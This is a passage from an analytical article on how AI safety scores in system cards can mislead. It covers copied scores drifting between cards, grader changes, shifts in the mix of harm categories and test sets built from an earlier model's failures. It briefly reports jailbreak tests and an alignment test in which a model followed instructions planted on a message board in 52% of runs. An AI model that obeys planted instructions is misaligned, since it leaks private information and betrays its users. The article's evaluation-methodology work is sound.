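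OpenAI describes the six unmarked categories as "comparable (i.e., not statistically significantly different)" to the previous model. This is too reassuring for the hate category. A small test can easily miss a real decline, so finding no significant difference doesn't establish that the two models are equally safe. The counts of newly safe and newly unsafe cases would let readers see how large a decline the test could have missed. Readers could also add the counts across categories for a more sensitive test of the overall change.

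### One model in four system cards

Readers who lack case-by-case results can still look for drift, a change in the published score of a model that is supposed to have stayed the same. For example, Anthropic first published Claude Fable 5's scores in June 2026 and repeated them in later cards as a comparison for newer models. The table gives Fable 5's scores as printed in four cards, with Fable 5.1's scores in the last column. "API" means that Anthropic tested the model without a system prompt (the standing instructions used on claude.ai).

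| Test | Fable 5 card, June | Sonnet 5 card, June | Opus 5 card, July | Fable 5.1 card, September | Fable 5.1's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe response rate, API | 96.94% | 96.94% | 96.94% | 96.94% | 94.67% |
| Safe response rate, claude.ai | 98.51% | 98.51% | 98.51% | **99.54%** | 99.53% |
| Over-refusal rate, API | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Over-refusal rate, claude.ai | 0.49% | 0.49% | 0.49% | **0.59%** | 0.34% |
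| Child safety conversations, API | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% | 84% |
| Child safety conversations, claude.ai | 96% | 96% | 96% | **98%** | 100% |
| Self-harm conversations, API | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Self-harm conversations, claude.ai | 96% | 96% | 96% | **100%** | 94% |

Fable 5.1's safe response rate on claude.ai in the September card is 1.02 points higher than Fable 5's in the July card. When both rates come from the September card, Fable 5.1's is 0.01 points lower. For self-harm conversations, the comparison across cards shows a fall of two points, while the September card shows a fall of six. Changes in the cases can therefore create a false gain or hide part of a decline. They can also make a real gain look smaller, because over-refusals fell by 0.25 points within the September card but by 0.15 across the two cards.

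Chance could reasonably explain the change in self-harm conversations. Fable 5's margins of error suggest that Anthropic used about 50 of them, so the rise from 96% to 100% is probably two conversations. Even the six-point gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in September would be only three conversations, and three changes in the same direction give a p-value of 0.25. The conversations also aren't perfectly matched. The simulated user responds to what the tested model writes, so conversations that start from the same scenario can soon differ.

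The change in the overall safe response rate is too large to be due to chance. Fable 5's score rose by 1.03 points, while the margins of error were 0.14 and 0.07. Its rate of unsafe responses fell by more than two-thirds, from 1.49% to 0.46%, although Anthropic lists it as the same model.

A changed system prompt is a plausible cause. In the June card, Anthropic described Fable 5's claude.ai results as a snapshot, because it updates system prompts and safety filters on a different schedule from models. It revised the claude.ai prompt before releasing Opus 5 and again before Fable 5.1, both times to improve answers about self-harm. More cautious instructions could also explain the small rise in over-refusals, though that rise may be due to chance.

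The safeguards around the model may have changed too. In June, Anthropic tested Fable 5 on claude.ai with its filters on and a mechanism that passes some requests to another model. In September, Anthropic said its harmful-request results came from tests without the additional production safeguards. Turning off a filter would normally lower a safety score, but no longer passing requests to another model could raise or lower it.

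The third possibility is a change to the prompts or the grader, which Anthropic's note about "routine evaluation updates" would cover. Fable 5's API scores are identical to the hundredth of a point in all four cards, which suggests that Anthropic copied them from one card to the next. If so, they can't be used to tell whether the test changed.

Copied scores are also a problem within a single card. The claude.ai scores of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are the same in July and September, at 98.54% and 99.20%. The September table therefore seems to combine a new result for Fable 5 with older results for the other two. Fable 5.1 appears almost a percentage point better than Opus 5 on claude.ai, but Fable 5's own score rose by about as much between the cards. Some or all of the difference could come from whatever caused that rise. Anthropic doesn't present the difference as a major gain and calls the overall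 results mixed. A date beside each score would let readers see which models Anthropic had tested together.

Drift matters less when the gain is much larger than the drift. Anthropic also updated the software for BBQ, a test of social bias, before it released Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5's accuracy on questions with enough information to answer fell from 84.5% in June to 84.1% in September. Mythos 5.1 scored 89.9%, a gain more than ten times the drift, so the update is very unlikely to explain it.

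### Keeping the grader fixed

A matched comparison also fails if the grader changes between the two models. Jiang (2026), in *Rewarding Success as Risk*, found an extreme example in VLA-Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models that control robots. Its grader is a program that adds to a model's "cost" when the robot does something unsafe, such as hitting an obstacle or knocking an object over, so a lower cost is supposed to mean a safer robot. The project rewrote this program in 2026 and labelled the revision "Bug fix (non-breaking change)".

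Jiang recorded 500 attempts by a model called π0 and 600 by another called SmolVLA on one set of tasks, and scored the same recordings with both versions of the evaluator:

| Model | Average cost, older evaluator | Average cost, revised evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| SmolVLA | 3.9 | 15.3 |

SmolVLA looks safer than π0 under the older evaluator, but π0 looks much safer under the revised one. Someone who compared each model's old cost with its new one would have concluded that π0 had become 83% safer and SmolVLA about four times as dangerous, even though the robots' movements were identical under both evaluators.

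To find the cause, Jiang tested both evaluators on a robot that never moved. The older evaluator still counted teapots as fallen in 87% of trials, and another group of objects as fallen in all 1,950 trials. It compared each object's position with a stored starting position that was wrong, by about 7 centimetres in some tasks. It also checked for falls only when the robot completed its task, so more capable models received more false penalties. Without the fall penalty, the gap between the two models under the older evaluator almost disappeared.

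The revised evaluator counted no falls in 5,720 trials with the motionless robot. Jiang still doesn't treat either ranking as a true measure of safety. The revision left the wrong starting positions in the software and switched to a check that they don't affect. Of the leaderboard's 30 entries, 26 have scores consistent with the older evaluator, although this doesn't prove that the older evaluator produced them.

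Developers of language models can do the same audit if they keep the old model's responses. They give those responses to the new grader and split the reported change into two parts:

reported change = (new model, new grader − old model, new grader) + (old model, new grader − old model, old grader)

Suppose the old report gave a pass rate of 85% and the new one gives 92%. If the new grader passes 90% of the old model's saved responses, five of the seven points come from the change in grader and two from the change in model. Regrading saved responses doesn't require access to the old model, so it can be done even if the developer has withdrawn it.

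As with the motionless robot, an auditor can pair every harmful prompt with the same flat refusal and send the pairs to the grader, which should pass them all. If it doesn't, the auditor has found a fault without running a model. The auditor can also send a set of clearly harmful answers to check whether the grader passes any that it should fail.

A fixed grader can still favour one model. HealthBench Professional tests how well and how safely models help clinicians. OpenAI found that it can reward longer answers because they have more chances to meet the marking criteria. GPT-5.5 Instant wrote longer answers than GPT-5.3 Instant and scored 6.9 points higher, or 5.5 points higher after OpenAI adjusted for length. A safety grader could similarly favour a model that adds more warnings to the same harmful content.

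Human reviewers can check for this with little effort, because a matched comparison identifies the cases where the two models received different verdicts. In the example with 200 prompts, the whole gain depends on 16 cases. Two people could read both models' responses to those cases in an afternoon, without knowing which model wrote which. They should also read a sample of the other 184, in case the grader gave both models the same verdict when only one deserved it.

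## Adjusting for a changed mix of harm categories

A matched comparison needs results for each case, or access to both models. Outside readers usually have neither, but some system cards give a score for each harm category. If an auditor also knows or can estimate how much each category counts towards the total, they can use simple arithmetic to calculate how much of a gain came from a change in the mix.

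### Splitting a gain into behaviour and composition

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the standard method of adjusting for a changed mix in 1955. Demographers need it to compare death rates, for example, because a country with many old people can have a higher death rate than another even if its people are healthier at every age.

Let w and p be a category's weight and safe response rate in the old report, and w′ and p′ the same figures in the new one. The change in the overall score is then

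S′ − S = Σ ½(w + w′)(p′ − p) + Σ ½(p + p′)(w′ − w)

The first sum is the behaviour effect, which multiplies each category's average weight by its change in rate. The second is the composition effect, which multiplies each category's average rate by its change in weight. The two effects add up to the total change in the score. For each category, the first expands to ½(wp′ − wp + w′p′ − w′p) and the second to ½(pw′ − pw + p′w′ − p′w). When these are added, the mixed terms cancel and leave w′p′ − wp, which is the category's contribution to the new score minus its contribution to the old one.

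Suppose a model responds safely to 98% of cases in one category and 80% in another. With equal weights, it scores 89%. If the first category's weight rises to 80% and the second's falls to 20%, it scores 94.4%. The behaviour effect is zero because neither rate changed, and the composition effect is 98 × 0.3 − 80 × 0.3, or 5.4 points, which is the whole gain.

The total can even rise when the model gets worse at everything:

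| Category | Old safe rate | New safe rate | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 98% | 97% | 50% | 80% |
| Harder | 80% | 76% | 50% | 20% |
| Overall | 89.0% | 92.8% | | |

The behaviour effect is 0.65 × (−1) + 0.35 × (−4), or −2.05 points. The composition effect is 97.5 × 0.3 − 78 × 0.3, or +5.85 points. Together they give the reported gain of 3.8 points. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses in the combined data.

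Economists use a related method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study wage gaps. According to the reference article *Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition*, it uses regression and can handle continuous outcomes, while Kitagawa's method compares rates across categories. Vaupel and Canudas Romo derived a version for averages that change continuously over time, such as the average age at childbearing, in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*. Kitagawa's method is enough for a safety test with a fixed list of harm categories.

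### Who took the SAT

Average scores on the SAT, a US college entrance exam, fell from the mid-1960s until about 1980. A panel appointed by the College Board, which owns the exam, published its findings on the decline in *On further examination* (Wirtz, 1977). Turnbull (1985) reviewed the research in *Student Change, Program Change* and divided the decline into two parts. A change in who took the exam seemed to explain the first part, mainly in the 1960s, fairly well. More teenagers were staying in education, so more pupils with relatively weak skills took the exam. Researchers found no comparable change in the test-takers to explain the second part, mainly in the 1970s.

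Another study, *Changes in the Verbal Abilities of High School Seniors* (1977), compared reading scores in 1960 and 1972 for SAT takers, college entrants and all high-school seniors. The average for all seniors fell too. A change in who took the SAT can't explain that fall, although weaker pupils staying in school until their final year could explain some of it. Estimates of the composition effect also depend on which characteristics researchers adjust for. The Mackinac Center's *What do other researchers have to say about the recent trends* attributes perhaps a fifth of the total decline in test scores to the ethnic mix of test-takers. An auditor should repeat the decomposition for every release, because an explanation that fits one change in a score may not fit the next.

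Comparisons between states go wrong in the same way. In a University of Kansas table of average SAT scores, Wisconsin scored 1236 and Rhode Island 958. But only 2% of Wisconsin's students took the test, compared with 95% of Rhode Island's, and the few who take it in a state like Wisconsin tend to be ambitious. According to a note under the table, rankings based on the scores alone are invalid.

Wisconsin's rank depends heavily on the adjustment. *Media Misses the Mark on Latest SAT Numbers*, an article by the Wisconsin advocacy group WILL, reports that the state ranked first on the SAT but only in the middle on the ACT, a rival exam, among states where more than 60% of students took the ACT. On the National Assessment's reading tests, adjusted for pupil demographics, Wisconsin ranked 20th in eighth grade and 32nd in fourth grade. These tests cover different pupils and skills, so the makeup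 of the SAT group may not explain the whole difference in rank.

In 1993, Mark Dynarski and Philip Gleason developed a method for adjusting SAT scores to control for participation and other characteristics of each state. The Cato Institute, a think tank, has since used an extended version to publish adjusted scores for every state back to 1972. But participation is only a rough guide to who took the exam, and a safety auditor with a separate score for each harm category has more direct evidence.

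### A new category in the Claude Mythos Preview card

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a safe response rate of 97.84%, down 1.43 points from 99.27% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had just added a harm category on illegal and controlled substances. Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the cases in that category, while Opus 4.6 failed fewer than 5%. Anthropic attributes the decline "almost entirely" to this category.

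The card doesn't give the category's exact scores or its weight, so an auditor can only estimate the gap without it. If the category has weight w and the gap within it is g, the gap on everything else is

(1.43 − w × g) / (1 − w)

The failure rates imply that g is more than 20 points. Anthropic counts 16 policy areas in its later cards, so equal weights would make w 6.25%. The substances category would then account for at least 1.25 of the 1.43 points, and the average gap on the other 15 areas would be at most 0.19 points. Mythos Preview could be ahead on those 15, because its failure rate on substances may have been well above 25%.

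Equal weights are an assumption, but a later result suggests they are roughly right. The safe response rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was about 10 points higher than Opus 4.7's on illegal substances and 0.55 points higher overall, at 97.98% compared with 97.43%. If the whole overall gain came from illegal substances, that category's weight would be 5.5%. At that weight, the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on all other categories would be at most 0.35 points.

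Results on other cases also support Anthropic's explanation:

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All categories | 97.84% | 99.27% |
| Illegal substances | Below 75% | Above 95% |
| Child sexual abuse and exploitation | 99.87% | 99.86% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.58% | 99.41% |
| Disordered eating | 98.20% | 98.55% |
| Separate harder test, without illegal substances | 99.14% | 99.19% |

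The two models are almost equal in every row that excludes substances. The harder test used different prompts, all in English, so it can't replace the standard test, but it covered most of the same policy areas.

If Anthropic had kept the old categories, Mythos Preview would probably have scored above 99.3%, about the same as Opus 4.6, and readers would not have seen the regression on drugs that the new category revealed. A developer could hide such a regression by removing the category, which would raise Mythos Preview's score by about 1.5 points without any change in its answers.

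Adding the category also made old scores out of date. Anthropic reported a safe response rate for Opus 4.6 of 99.64% in that model's own card and 99.27% in the Mythos Preview card. A reader who used the older figure would overstate the decline by 0.37 points. With equal weights, the new category explains at most 0.29 of those points, because Opus 4.6 failed fewer than 5% of the cases in that category. The rest must come from other changes to the test. For example, Anthropic had split disordered eating from self-harm and merged two child-safety sets. An auditor has to match up split and merged categories before using the formula.

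Illegal substances also affected the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which was 1.67 points below that of Opus 5 without a system prompt. Anthropic says that most of this gap came from substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. If the 16 categories have equal weight, Fable 5.1 scored at least 13 points lower than Opus 5 on substances. If developers published the score for each category, readers could see a change this large directly instead of inferring it from the average.

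### Which weights to use

Kitagawa's formula uses the average of the old and new weights, but an auditor can also choose one set and apply it to both models. Demographers call this standardisation. For the example in which both categories got worse, the results are:

| Weights (easier / harder) | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test (50 / 50) | 89.0% | 86.5% | −2.5 |
| New test (80 / 20) | 94.4% | 92.8% | −1.6 |
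| Average of the two (65 / 35) | 91.7% | 89.65% | −2.05 |
| By severity (20 / 80) | 83.6% | 80.2% | −3.4 |

Every choice of weights shows a decline because both rates fell. When one category improves and another worsens, the direction of the overall change can depend on the weights. If the easier category gains two points and the harder one loses three, the overall score falls by half a point with equal weights but rises by one point when the easier category has a weight of 80%. The two changes cancel when that weight is 60%.

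Old weights are a natural choice for checking a claim of progress because they give the score the new model would have had on the mix readers already know. New weights are better if the developer changed the mix to reflect current risks. An auditor should calculate the change in the average under both. If the direction is the same, the choice of weights matters little, and either average is a reasonable summary. If the direction differs, the auditor should report the categories separately and not claim an overall gain or loss.

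Equal weights make sense when the number of prompts in each category reflects only how many the developer happened to write. The result still depends on how the developer drew the categories, since splitting one topic into two categories doubles its weight relative to the others.

Weighting by severity comes closest to what most people care about, because one set of working instructions for a biological weapon could do far more damage than many careless answers about drug doses. It also leaves the most room for judgement. At equal weights, substances account for at least 1.25 points of the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. If someone gave substances a weight of 1% because the harm is usually limited to the user, that minimum would fall to 0.2 points. Both weights are defensible, so a developer could choose whichever favours its new model. To prevent this, developers should set severity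 weights before testing and publish them with the unweighted rates.

The choice of languages affects the average in the same way. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic added Hindi to the six languages it already tested. The over-refusal rates for the seven languages average out to the published totals, so each language counts for one seventh. This makes it possible to calculate what the result would have been without Hindi:

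| Over-refusal rate | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Improvement in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six languages | 0.72% | 0.62% | 0.10 |
| Seven languages | 0.83% | 0.68% | 0.15 |

Adding Hindi made both models look worse but increased the reported improvement by about half. The comparisons with and without Hindi are both fair because each uses the same languages for both models. But a reader who compared Opus 4.5's rate on six languages with Opus 4.6's rate on seven would find an improvement of only about 0.04 points.

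### A category with no earlier score

The formula needs an old rate for every category, and a new category has none unless the developer runs the old model on it. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6, so readers can tell that the poor result on substances was specific to the new model and not just a sign that the category is hard.

Without that result, an auditor could try every possible old rate from 0% to 100%. For a new category with a weight of 6.25%, the estimated behaviour effect would then vary by 3.1 points, far more than most gains developers report. It is more useful to leave the category out of the comparison, rescale the remaining weights to add up to 100%, and compare the models on the categories they share. The auditor should then report the new category's score separately, because omitting it would have hidden the one large difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

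### Changes inside a category

The method can adjust only for shifts between the categories it has, so it misses shifts within a category. Suppose half the questions in a drugs category are about dosing, which a model answers safely 60% of the time, and half are about making drugs, which it answers safely 98% of the time. The model scores 79% in that category. If the developer later refreshes the prompts so that only a fifth are about dosing, the score rises to 90.4%. The category's weight hasn't changed, so the method wrongly counts the whole rise as better behaviour. In a test with 16 equally weighted categories, this adds 0.7 points to the overall score, more than Opus 4.8 gained over Opus 4.7.

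Economists have run into this problem with wage gaps. Black workers in the US earned less than white workers with the same amount of schooling. *Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition* explains that part of this gap reflected differences in school quality, which the amount of schooling doesn't capture. Attributing the whole gap to direct discrimination by employers would therefore have overstated the effect of that discrimination.

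Anthropic's test of Claude Code, its coding tool, changed in a similar way when 12 harder cases were added to the malicious requests for Mythos Preview. Earlier models often failed the new ransomware tasks, so their scores were lower than in previous system cards. Because the new cases were still categorised as "malicious", Kitagawa's method would attribute the drop to worse behaviour, even though the models hadn't changed. Anthropic avoided this problem by scoring the earlier models on the new set too. Mythos Preview refused 96.72% of the malicious requests, compared with 83.31% for Opus 4.6, but without separate results for the old and new cases, readers can't tell how much of that lead depends on the 12 additions.

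A change of grader also shows up as a behaviour effect. Between the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 cards, Anthropic replaced the model that grades single prompts with a newer one that catches more moderate violations. Mythos Preview's safe response rate fell from 97.84% to 97.23%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 98.53% to 98.18%. An auditor can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because the drop was 0.61 points for Mythos Preview and 0.35 for Sonnet 4.6.

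Finer categories help with changes in the prompts, but each contains fewer cases, so its rate is less certain. As a compromise, the auditor can start with the broad categories, find the few that account for most of the change, and ask the developer for a matched comparison of only those. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, that would mean rerunning one category out of 16.

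## Test cases chosen because an earlier model failed them

A matched comparison can still mislead if the developer chose the cases because the old model had failed them. Many safety tests are built this way. They help developers find and fix weaknesses, but they put the old model at a disadvantage because they include cases it failed by chance and cases that expose its particular blind spots. A new model can score far better on such a test without being any safer.

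### Regression to the mean

Cases chosen for an extreme result usually give a result closer to the average the next time, because luck contributed to the first one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It affects tests of language models because a model can answer the same prompt safely one time and unsafely the next.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts. The old model answers 9,000 of them unsafely 2% of the time and the other 1,000 unsafely half the time. In one run, it fails about 180 of the first group and 500 of the second, or 680 in all (6.8%). The developer saves those 680 prompts as a new test.

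If the developer runs the same model on this test again, it fails about 2% of the 180 prompts and half of the 500, for a total of about 254 prompts, or 37%. The model failed all 680 the first time, so its safe response rate has gone from 0% to 63% with no change in the model.

Suppose a new model also fails 6.8% of the 10,000 prompts, but its failures are unrelated to the old model's. The 680 prompts are no harder for it than any others, so it fails about 46 of them, or 6.8%. It scores 93% on the test and the old model scores 63%, although the two are equally safe.

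The size of this false lead depends on how far the models share weak spots. Let p be the old model's chance of failing a given prompt, and q the new model's. On the prompts that the old model failed in one run, the expected failure rates are

old model, run again = mean(p) + variance(p) / mean(p)

new model = mean(q) + covariance(p, q) / mean(p)

In the example, the variance term adds 30.5 points to the old model's 6.8% failure rate, while the covariance is zero and adds nothing to the new model's. If q varied as much as p and their correlation were 0.5, the new model would fail 22% of the test and its false lead would be about 15 points. If the two models had identical weak spots, the lead would disappear. Successive models from one company usually share some training data and methods, so their weak spots are likely to overlap somewhat.

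Keeping only the prompts that the old model fails repeatedly can increase the new model's false lead. If the developer kept those that the old model failed in all three runs, nearly all would come from the harder thousand. On the next run, the old model would fail half of them and the new model would still fail only 6.8%, so the false lead would grow to 43 percentage points.

Selecting apparent failures also selects safe answers that the grader wrongly flagged. If the grader in the example wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers, 93 of the 773 apparent failures, or 12%, would be safe answers. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate, down from 0.943 for its predecessor. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations, so these answers were misgraded. A developer who saved such apparent failures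 for the next test would be adding harmless cases to it.

### Chile's low-scoring schools

Economists faced the same problem when they evaluated Chile's 900 Schools Program (P-900), which gave extra resources to schools whose average test scores fell below a cutoff. A school's average depends partly on luck, such as an unusually weak year group. Many schools below the cutoff had therefore just had a bad year, and those schools' scores would probably have risen next time without any help.

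Suppose a programme admits schools that score below 50 on a test, and two schools both average 52 in a normal year. One has a bad year, scores 48 and enters the programme. The other has a good year, scores 56 and stays out. If both return to 52 at the next test, the first gains four points and the second loses four. Someone who compared these changes would credit the programme with eight points, even if it had no effect.

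Chay, McEwan and Urquiola (2005) showed in *The Central Role of Noise in Evaluating Interventions That Use Test Scores* that conventional methods had overstated the effect of P-900 for this reason. They corrected for this with a regression-discontinuity design, which compares schools just below the cutoff with schools just above it. Schools that scored 49.5 and 50.5 have had about the same luck on average, so their scores should rebound by about the same amount. Only the schools below the cutoff received help, so any jump in gains at the cutoff is the programme's effect.

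After this correction, Chay and colleagues still found that P-900 had raised scores, but by much less than was widely believed. Their method works best for schools near the cutoff and gives less information about the weakest schools, which may have benefited more or less than the others.

An AI developer can measure the effect of luck by running the old model again, but luck explains only part of the false gain. In the example with 680 prompts, the new model still had a false lead of 30.5 points after the rerun because it tended to fail on different prompts than the old model.

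### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced the Production Benchmarks that July as a harder alternative to the company's saturated standard set. ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, beat the earlier o3 model in all 11 categories, by between 0.7 and 14.5 points. OpenAI described the test conversations as representative of production data. In October it said it had built the benchmarks around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally. It didn't name those models, but if o3 was one of them, some of the agent's lead came from how the cases were chosen.

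The October explanation appears in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares two versions of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. The company had updated the model on 3 October to respond better to users in distress. It also created two new test sets. The mental health set covers possible delusions, psychosis or mania, and the emotional reliance set covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. These are some of the scores:

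| Category | August version | October version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 | +65.3 |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 | +46.9 |
| Exploitative sexual content | 0.785 | 0.910 | +12.5 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | +8.5 |
| Self-harm intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | +5.9 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 | −0.8 |

The median gain across the 11 older categories was 5.3 points. OpenAI introduced those categories before it released the August version, so that version's failures probably had little influence on which cases were chosen. The August version was one of OpenAI's existing models when it built the two new sets. Selection could therefore explain why the new categories improved so much more than the old ones, but so could the training, which focused on mental health and emotional reliance.

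Bad luck in a single run can't explain much of the August version's score. OpenAI later ran that version on the new sets, and it failed 73% of the mental health cases, compared with 37% for the rerun in the example, so its failures on these conversations were fairly consistent. It's unclear how many of them another model would have shared.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1 gives some evidence, because it includes GPT-5 Thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it replies. The October update was to GPT-5 Instant, so GPT-5 Thinking can serve as a rough placebo, showing how well a different model does without the new training:

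| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Average of the other 11 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August | 0.251 | 0.688 | 0.820 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.466 | 0.812 | 0.930 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October | 0.944 | 0.986 | 0.900 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.883 | 0.945 | 0.924 |

On mental health, GPT-5 Thinking scored 21.5 points higher than the August version of GPT-5 Instant, while the October version scored 69.3 points higher. GPT-5 Thinking led by 11 points in the other categories, so only about half of its mental health lead is unusual. Its 12.4-point lead on emotional reliance is about what its general performance would predict. This suggests most of the October gain on mental health was real. However, GPT-5 Thinking may share many of GPT-5 Instant's weaknesses, and OpenAI may also have used GPT-5 Thinking's failures to choose the cases. Either would lower its score and hide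 some of the effect of selection.

The August version's score on emotional reliance also rose from 0.507 in the addendum to 0.688 in the GPT-5.1 card. As a result, the October version's gain in that category shrank from 46.9 points to 29.8. OpenAI had warned that its new evaluations might evolve, and a change in the cases or the grader could explain the difference.

### Evidence that the improvement was real

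OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes what the company did to fix the failures. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal responses or rating the model's answers. The company also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in these conversations and trained the model on the problems it had found. If this training worked, we would expect a large improvement on the cases that motivated it.

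Clinicians also compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on challenging conversations. They found 39% fewer undesired responses on mental health, 42% fewer on emotional reliance and 52% fewer on self-harm. These results don't depend on the automated grader, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. They can't show how much the test scores exaggerate the gain over the August version, because the clinicians' baseline was GPT-4o.

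On the mental health test set, the rate of unsafe responses fell by 90%, from 72.7% to 7.4%. OpenAI estimated that responses that did not fully meet its standards fell by 65% in production traffic. A 65% fall on the test set would have left about 25% of responses unsafe. Choosing cases that an earlier model failed could account for some of the difference between the two reductions, but so could the different standards and the milder conversations in ordinary traffic.

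Later models don't always do better on test sets built from an earlier model's failures. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 6.1 points lower than the October version on mental health and 4.1 points lower on emotional reliance, while its average in the other categories rose. The original mental health set had more than 1,000 conversations, so a fall of 6.1 points is too large to be chance. GPT-5.5 Instant also declined on several Production Benchmarks. These declines suggest that selection doesn't give every new model an overwhelming advantage. However, selection may favor later models over the one whose failures supplied the cases without favoring one later model over another.

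Developers also have a practical reason to collect failures. If a model answers one random prompt in 2,000 unsafely, a test of 10,000 random prompts produces about five failures, which is too few to tell whether the next model has halved the rate. A test of 1,000 difficult prompts could produce hundreds. OpenAI says it selects examples for their high likelihood of causing undesired responses. It usually warns, accurately, that the error rates don't represent average traffic. That warning concerns the level of each score, but readers also need to know that selection can exaggerate the difference between two scores.

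The evidence suggests a substantial improvement, but readers can't tell from the two headline scores how much of the October gain is inflated.

### Attacks designed to beat earlier models

For GPT-6 Astra's static jailbreak test, OpenAI instructed attacker models to write prompts that would get past its GPT models. The card calls the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol "expected" because the prompts were designed to jailbreak earlier models. That design favours Astra, because an attack that exploits a quirk of an earlier model may fail against Astra even if Astra has just as many quirks of its own.

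Half of the prompts came from an attacker held out of training, which helps show whether Astra recognises only familiar attacks. This doesn't remove the disadvantage to earlier models if that attacker also developed its prompts against them.

The same problem may affect the refusal rates on cyber jailbreaks that OpenAI published in a post two days before it released Astra, which were 91.5% for Astra and 59% for Sol. In the post, OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose the requests, but its description fits the cybersecurity part of the static set in the system card, which also measures the share of attacks that each model refused. If the figures come from that set or a similar one, selection probably accounts for part of Astra's 32.5-point lead.

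Astra also did better against attackers that adapt over several turns. These attackers tailor their attacks at least partly to the model they face. OpenAI kept them out of training as well. This result is better evidence that Astra is more robust, but OpenAI derived the attackers from earlier red-teaming exercises, so they may be better suited to exploiting older models' weaknesses.

Developers can select for a model's failures when designing a test as well as when choosing prompts. In one of Astra's alignment tests, an agent finds a message board with planted instructions, such as a request to disclose private information. OpenAI says it repeatedly revised this test to elicit bad behaviour. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. If the designers used Sol while revising the test, they were searching specifically for Sol's weaknesses. A similar search with Astra might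 have found a different scenario in which Astra did worse.

The card's test of factual errors selects its cases even more directly, using conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a mistake. One of its measures is whether a model repeats that exact mistake. Almost any other model has an advantage over the one that made the mistake, and even that model would sometimes avoid it on a second attempt. OpenAI found that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to repeat flagged errors. This comparison is fair only if few of the flagged answers came from Sol.

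### Ways to remove the advantage

The table shows the results of several test designs for the two equally safe models in the example, whose failures are unrelated:

| Test set | Old model fails | New model fails | False lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model's failures, using its original answers | 100% | 6.8% | 93.2 |
| Old model's failures, with the old model run again | 37.3% | 6.8% | 30.5 |
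| Both models' failures, with both run again | About 22% | About 22% | 0 |
| Failures of an unrelated third model | 6.8% | 6.8% | 0 |
| Fresh sample, chosen without regard to failures | 6.8% | 6.8% | 0 |

A developer should at least use one run of the old model to select cases and a separate run to score it. This takes little extra work and prevents the worst error, which is to score the old model on the same failed answers used to select the cases. The new model still gets a large false lead, as the second row shows.

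Choosing test cases that either the old or the new model failed treats the two models equally. The developer runs both on the same large pool of prompts, keeps every prompt that either failed, and then runs both again on those prompts. For jailbreaks, the developer gives attackers the same time and budget against each model, then tests both models on all the resulting attacks. But the developer has to rebuild the test for every new model, which makes long-term trends harder to follow.

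A developer can instead select cases using models outside the comparison. OpenAI based the prompts in its gender bias test on scenarios in which GPT-4o-mini often gave biased answers, then used them to compare three much later models. Selecting cases with several unrelated models is better than using one, because a case that most of them fail is probably hard in general. In practice, models share some weaknesses, so a set chosen this way would be harder than the table implies.

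The simplest remedy is to collect a fresh sample. The developer selects new conversations by the same rule as before, such as topic and date, and keeps them regardless of how any model answered. To include enough difficult cases, it can choose long conversations or ask experts which prompts look hardest. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported results on both the Production Benchmarks and broadly representative prompts. It took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each. It also had GPT-5.4 Thinking redo its own replies, and the results differed from the originals. OpenAI takes this difference as a sign of bias in its method, which it calls experimental.

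A developer that has only the failure-selected set can also test a placebo model, which is an unrelated model that fails about as often as the old one on ordinary prompts and was not trained on the collected failures. In the example, the placebo would score about 93%, the same as the new model, which would show that the new model's lead over the old one did not reflect a real improvement. If the new model scored 97% instead, its lead over the placebo would be about four points, a much better estimate of the real improvement than its 34-point lead over the old model.

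### JMedEthicBench's check for filtering bias

Selection can also favour the models used to choose the cases. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical ethics, tested for this. Five language models wrote 3,350 harmful questions based on guidelines from the Japan Medical Association, and five other models responded to them. The researchers kept the 1,935 questions that at least two of those five refused, and used them to generate longer conversations that try to wear down a model's resistance.

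Because the filter kept questions that models had refused, it could flatter the five model families that took part. Liu and colleagues compared 15 models from those families with three outsiders: Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2. Scores run from 1 to 10, and higher is safer:

| Group | Models | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
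| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |
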